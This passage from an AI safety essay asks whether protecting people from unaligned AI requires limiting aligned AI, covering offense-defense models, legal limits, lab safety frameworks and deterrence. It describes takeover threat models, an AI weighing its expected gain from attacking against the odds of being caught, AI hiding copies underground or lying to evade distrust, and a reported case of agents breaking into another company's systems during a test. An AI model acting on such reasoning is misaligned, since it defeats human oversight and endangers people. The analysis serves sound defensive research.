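Storage protects Paul from persuasion only because he isn't thinking while he is frozen, so he still has to work out what he wants after he wakes up. By then the world may have changed so much that he depends on his AI to explain nearly everything to him, which would give anyone who had tampered with the AI an ideal opportunity to manipulate him.

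## Does protecting people require limits on aligned AI?

Keeping Paul alive and in his right mind takes money and attention, but most of the protections described so far leave his AI free to compete. This matters because the strategy-stealing assumption requires humans with aligned AI to gain influence as fast as an unaligned AI does. If people can be safe only when their own AI holds back, an AI that doesn't hold back will gain influence faster than they do.

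Whether a protection limits aligned AI depends mostly on whom it targets. *Hardening* makes people more difficult to hurt or mislead. *Disarming* keeps dangerous tools away from attackers. *Binding* applies the same rule to every AI, including aligned ones.

| Protection | Examples | What aligned AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening people | Masks, air filters, warnings about manipulation | Money and some speed |
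| Disarming attackers | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, guarded model weights, refusals of dangerous requests | Nothing, if people can tell it from an attacker; otherwise, the same tools |
| Binding every AI | A ban on manipulation, mandatory human approval, a pause in development | Whatever the rule forbids |

Disarming is the hardest to classify, because a company that gets a request about a dangerous virus often can't tell whether the customer wants to make a vaccine or start an outbreak. Suppose 100,000 people make such requests, ten of them are attackers, and the company turns away 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. It then stops nine attackers and about 5,000 honest researchers.

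That may be an excellent trade if each attacker could kill millions of people. But it still limits aligned AI, because those 5,000 researchers can't use AI for work that the tenth attacker can still use it for.

### Does a defender need the attacker's skills?

Chris van Merwijk argued in *An AI defense offense symmetry thesis* (2022) that weak AI can't protect people from strong AI. His thesis is that aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AIs it defends against if it is to protect people indefinitely without itself harming humanity's potential. Given the same resources as the attacker, it should be able to do the same damage.

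The defender may need more or less of some of these capabilities than the attacker, and it may need others too. For example, police who hunt terrorists have to be able to win a gunfight, but they also have to track suspects.

Van Merwijk offers several reasons to believe this. Hackers and security specialists both have to understand how software works and fails, and both have to search for weaknesses. A defender can't wait to see which weakness the attacker uses if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Even a very lopsided conflict can also contain evenly matched fights. An army and a guerrilla force have different aims and methods, but when their soldiers meet, both sides need people who can shoot.

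He admits that he hasn't argued for the thesis carefully, and he raises a good objection himself. An attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none, which can sometimes be done without looking for them one at a time. For example, engineers can write *formally verified* software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. This can rule out whole categories of attack, and it takes very different skills from hacking.

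Masks and air filters support the objection even better. A filter stops germs that nobody has designed yet, and the person who installs it doesn't need to know any virology. Medicine fits the thesis more closely, because an AI that designs a drug against an engineered germ has to understand how the germ infects cells, and much of that knowledge would also help it design such a germ.

Persuasion seems to be in between. Christiano expects that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as choosing one, which is van Merwijk's thesis applied to minds. In the experiment with AI "wardens", a weaker AI roughly halved a stronger one's success rate, which suggests that a weaker AI can still help. But Paul's mind can't be verified the way software can, because nobody can write the specification for it.

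The symmetry thesis, which is easily confused with the strategy-stealing assumption, is that aligned AI has to be at least as capable as its attacker to protect people. The strategy-stealing assumption is that matching the attacker's capability is enough. If both are true, any rule that keeps aligned AI below the attacker's level is dangerous. If the symmetry thesis is false for a particular threat, people can be safe from that threat even if aligned AI is weaker in that area.

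An AI can also have a dangerous capability without being allowed to use it, just as a bank can employ people who know how to rob banks but don't. Restricting what an aligned AI does is often much less of a handicap than restricting what it knows. For example, if Paul's AI understands plagues but may never make one, it gives up very little, because a plague could kill Paul.

### What happens as both sides invest more?

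In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the offense-defense balance changes when attackers and defenders both spend more, although people often talk about the balance as if it were fixed for a given technology.

One of their models concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that the people who make and use the software don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to exploit is then

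A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose N is 100 and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for "offensive-then-defensive".

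They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. In general, four conditions are enough to produce the pattern:

1. If the defender fully protects a point, attacks there fail.
2. With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
3. With less spending, the attacker can find a gap.
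4. The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but a success at even one point does real harm.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. Suppose a ship's defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average and a thousand produce a hundred, so greater spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

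Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and social engineering (tricking people rather than breaking software) to future work. Applied to pathogens, their conditions suggest that people could in principle put good air filters in every building, because the number of buildings is limited. The most dangerous time might be the years when engineered germs are already cheap to make but half the buildings still have no filter.

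Defending against persuasion looks more like missile defense. Nobody knows how to protect a mind completely, and nobody can list every possible argument and block each one. Giving a few leaders much better protection than everyone else would reduce the number of targets, but it wouldn't make those leaders' protection complete.

A large majority also helps in the zero-day model, but it can lose much of its advantage by depending on very complicated systems. Suppose humans search for flaws 99 times as hard as the AI. If the system has 100 flaws, the expected number of zero days the AI holds is never more than about 0.25, compared with up to 25 when both sides search equally hard. If the system has 10,000 flaws, the maximum rises to about 25 again, and the AI may need only one.

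The model assumes that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. People therefore have good reason to want an aligned AI that looks for flaws the way the attacker does, rather than one that its developers have deliberately kept ignorant of attacks.

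Some researchers doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful concept. Lohn thinks it probably isn't feasible, or even desirable, to define a single balance for cybersecurity. People use the term for the cost of an attack, the damage it does, the leverage it gives, and the inconvenience of remembering many passwords.

More recent critics add that a defense in one conflict can make another conflict more dangerous. A country that vaccinates only its own people against a germ becomes safer, but also becomes the only country that could release the germ without much fear. Masks for everybody wouldn't create this problem. The criticism applies mostly to human attackers, since an AI that doesn't need people has no reason to fear the germ anyway.

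### Laws that only one side obeys

Even an aligned AI with every skill it needs may not be free to use them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that law, social norms and people's distrust of AI would hold good AI back. An out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the thinking people can) can ignore the law and social norms, and it can get around distrust by hiding or lying.

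*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines the legal part of this problem. A person or company owns the defending AI and is liable for what it does, so the AI, unlike the attacker, can't spread to servers it has hacked, spend money from stolen accounts, or manipulate people into helping it.

The defender has its own advantages, including lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and help from the authorities. If humans hold 99% of the world's resources, these advantages seem likely to outweigh anything the AI can steal, at least in a slow contest. They may not be enough against a fast attack, because officials may need days to approve a response to something that takes hours.

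The defending AI's powers would also depend on who it worked for, such as a private security company, the police or the army. Suppose Paul's AI discovers a dangerous AI running on somebody else's computers. If the owner agrees, Paul's AI can shut it down. If the owner refuses, perhaps only an official police AI could legally do so, and only after the dangerous AI had broken a law. Nobody would have legal grounds to stop an AI that could take over without breaking any law.

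Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but the looser rules might themselves threaten people or make their lives worse. The essay mentions transmissible vaccines, which spread from person to person. One might protect people whom no clinic could reach in time. Attackers can spread a germ without anyone's consent, but the essay questions whether it would be legal or acceptable for defenders to release a vaccine that infects people who never agreed to it.

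Several imperfect defenses can work well together, because an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. But this doesn't help if the attacker can avoid most of them. According to the essay's "single domain theorem", the whole defense fails if offense wins in just one area that is sufficient for a takeover. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it is a useful warning against judging defenses by their average success rate. Suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks in each of four areas and 50% in a fifth. They stop about 89% on average, but an attacker who knows this will choose the fifth area and succeed half the time.

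A rule that weakened aligned AI in one critical area could undo a lot of protection elsewhere. The essay rates biology as strongly favoring offense and cybersecurity as moderately favoring it, though it calls these ratings speculative.

Legal limits don't refute the strategy-stealing assumption if it is only about which strategies exist, since people could break their own laws. But many people would rather keep those laws, just as they would rather not release a plague, so the existence of these strategies doesn't help them much.

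### Who gets to use dangerous capabilities?

AI companies already restrict some of the capabilities that defenders might want. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with *High* capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open up new routes, OpenAI classifies its capability as *Critical* and requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

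In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Defenders would want to find those flaws first.

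OpenAI called this assessment preliminary. It planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing the model.

Defenders who pass a company's checks can get less restricted models than the public. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-cyber less restricted for trusted security researchers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a program that gives a less restricted model to vetted customers in biological fields such as biodefense.

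A well-known laboratory or security company can therefore still get much of what it needs. The rules probably do more to slow smaller defenders, such as a rural hospital's only computer specialist or a good biologist at an institution OpenAI has never heard of. These defenders are often already the least protected, because small organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented specialists, as Lohn notes.

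Restricting AI to vetted users does less damage in cybersecurity than it might seem to. If a vetted researcher finds a flaw and the company fixes it, everybody who installs the update is safer. A doctor facing a new disease has a harder time, because somebody still has to make the drug and get it to patients.

Other restrictions slow the AI companies themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some work on its most advanced models and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. The new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people couldn't continue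 their work until it met the new requirements.

These limits have lasted beyond the first pause. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

But these limits are weak evidence of how much human fragility disadvantages people who have aligned AI. OpenAI relies on isolation because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, while the strategy-stealing assumption is about people who already have aligned AI. If OpenAI could reliably tell which of its models were aligned, it could let those work without isolation and keep the others isolated. Better tests for alignment should make some of today's restrictions unnecessary.

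Until then, a company's own rules bind only that company, which is an obvious weakness. A pause of a few weeks does it little harm, but a developer that is always slower than the rest will fall behind.

### Rules against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, though not persuasion in general. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm.

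In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. It relies instead on its Model Spec (a public document about how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

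The framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual change in public opinion may not meet the last condition, because people can change their minds back. But if somebody persuades Paul to sign away control of a powerful AI, he may never get it back. Dropping persuasion makes more sense for a chatbot that talks to millions of voters than for an AI that talks to the few people in charge of other AIs.

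OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is now one of its five core values, and models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully follow the document.

These rules mostly affect companies that already obey the law. They may protect Paul from the products he uses every day, which is valuable because a trusted assistant has many chances to mislead him. But they do much less to protect him from an unaligned AI that ignores them.

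Limits on manipulation also take away one way for aligned AI to gain influence. If an unaligned AI wins customers and allies by manipulating them, an aligned AI that obeys European law can't do the same. This loss is probably small, since inventing evidence didn't make chatbots more persuasive in the experiments on political opinions. But nobody has tested manipulation over months or years.

A ban on *all* persuasion by AI would block many more good uses. Paul's AI couldn't argue that his new adviser was lying to him, or try to convince his neighbors to install air filters. Even OpenAI's narrower limits on lobbying could hinder a group that wanted to use OpenAI's tools to campaign for a national stockpile of masks.

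### Stopping the minority

Christiano's other answer is that a large majority may not need to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority. If humans with 99% of the world's resources can shut down the AI before it releases a plague, they don't need an equivalent weapon. To do that, they have to detect the threat, agree on a response, and act before the attack.

An attacker needs to escape detection only once to succeed. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill the British prime minister in 1984, it warned the government that "we have only to be lucky once". But an attacker has to stay hidden throughout its preparations, and each purchase, message or helper is another chance for somebody to notice. A plan that needs thousands of helpers is therefore much easier to stop than one that needs a single laboratory.

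The risk of discovery might also deter an AI from trying. Suppose an AI cares only about its share of influence. It keeps its 1% if it behaves, gets 100% if its attack succeeds, and gets nothing if people catch it. If the chance of getting caught is q, attacking gives it an expected share of

100% × (1 − q),

which is more than 1% whenever q is below 99%. An AI that already has half of all resources would stop at any q above 50%. The large majority that can easily afford a defense therefore has an opponent that is very hard to deter, because an AI with 1% has so little to lose.

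People could make deterrence easier by offering the AI a larger share of the future for behaving well. If it could count on keeping 10%, the chance of catching it would only need to exceed 90%. This would work only if the AI believed the offer, and it would leave people with a smaller share. Even if inspections didn't deter the AI, inspectors who caught 95% of its attempts would stop those attempts.

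Agreement may be even harder. Taylor's theorem doesn't require the 99 human groups to cooperate, but to stop the AI, they have to agree on who may inspect whose computers and what counts as a threat. Each group would prefer to inspect the others and keep its own secrets.

The majority might also shrink by choice. In the comments on his post, Christiano worries about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Some people argue that an AI-run society would be morally or practically better, and they might want their own AI to take over.

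*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that aligned AI doesn't solve the political problem of stopping dangerous AI projects. Governments can already block such a project before anyone deploys the AI if they have enough political support, and without that support a law-abiding AI can't block it either. Aligned AI could still make agreements easier to reach, for instance by checking whether everyone was keeping to them.

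The majority also has to act before an attack, because a successful plague may leave nobody alive to hold a trial. Courts usually punish people after they have done something wrong, but here people would have to shut down some AIs on suspicion, and they would sometimes be mistaken.

Acting first can make sense even when it is expensive. Suppose humans must spend $5 to destroy whatever the AI protects with $1, but $20 to block an attack that costs the AI $1. Both rates are terrible for humans, but attacking first is much better. This assumes that people can find all of the AI's resources. An AI with a working copy underground or in space might survive the attack and retaliate, and a very capable one might have built something that inspectors didn't know to look for.

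This kind of enforcement would limit aligned AI as well. Inspectors can't find out which AIs are unaligned without examining the others too, so Paul's AI might have to register its computers, keep records and wait for permission to use large amounts of computing power. These rules put Paul's AI at little disadvantage if every AI follows them, but if the unaligned AI escapes inspection, they slow down only the AIs that comply. Humans with 99% of the resources could tolerate this for a long time, but humans with 50% might not.

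Stopping the minority is therefore an alternative to strategy-stealing, and it doesn't make the strategy-stealing assumption true. Even if a world government shut down every dangerous AI, a small group of humans on its own still couldn't match an equally rich AI that was willing to kill everyone. If the assumption were true, humans with half of the world's resources could expect to keep about half of the influence. They couldn't count on policing for that, because they would be no stronger than the side they had to police.

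Wei Dai observed in the comments that if the assumption is false and too hard to make true, it would make more sense to try something else, such as gaining a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI, or getting the world's governments to prevent it together. Part of the appeal of strategy-stealing was that people with competitive aligned AI might not have to do either.
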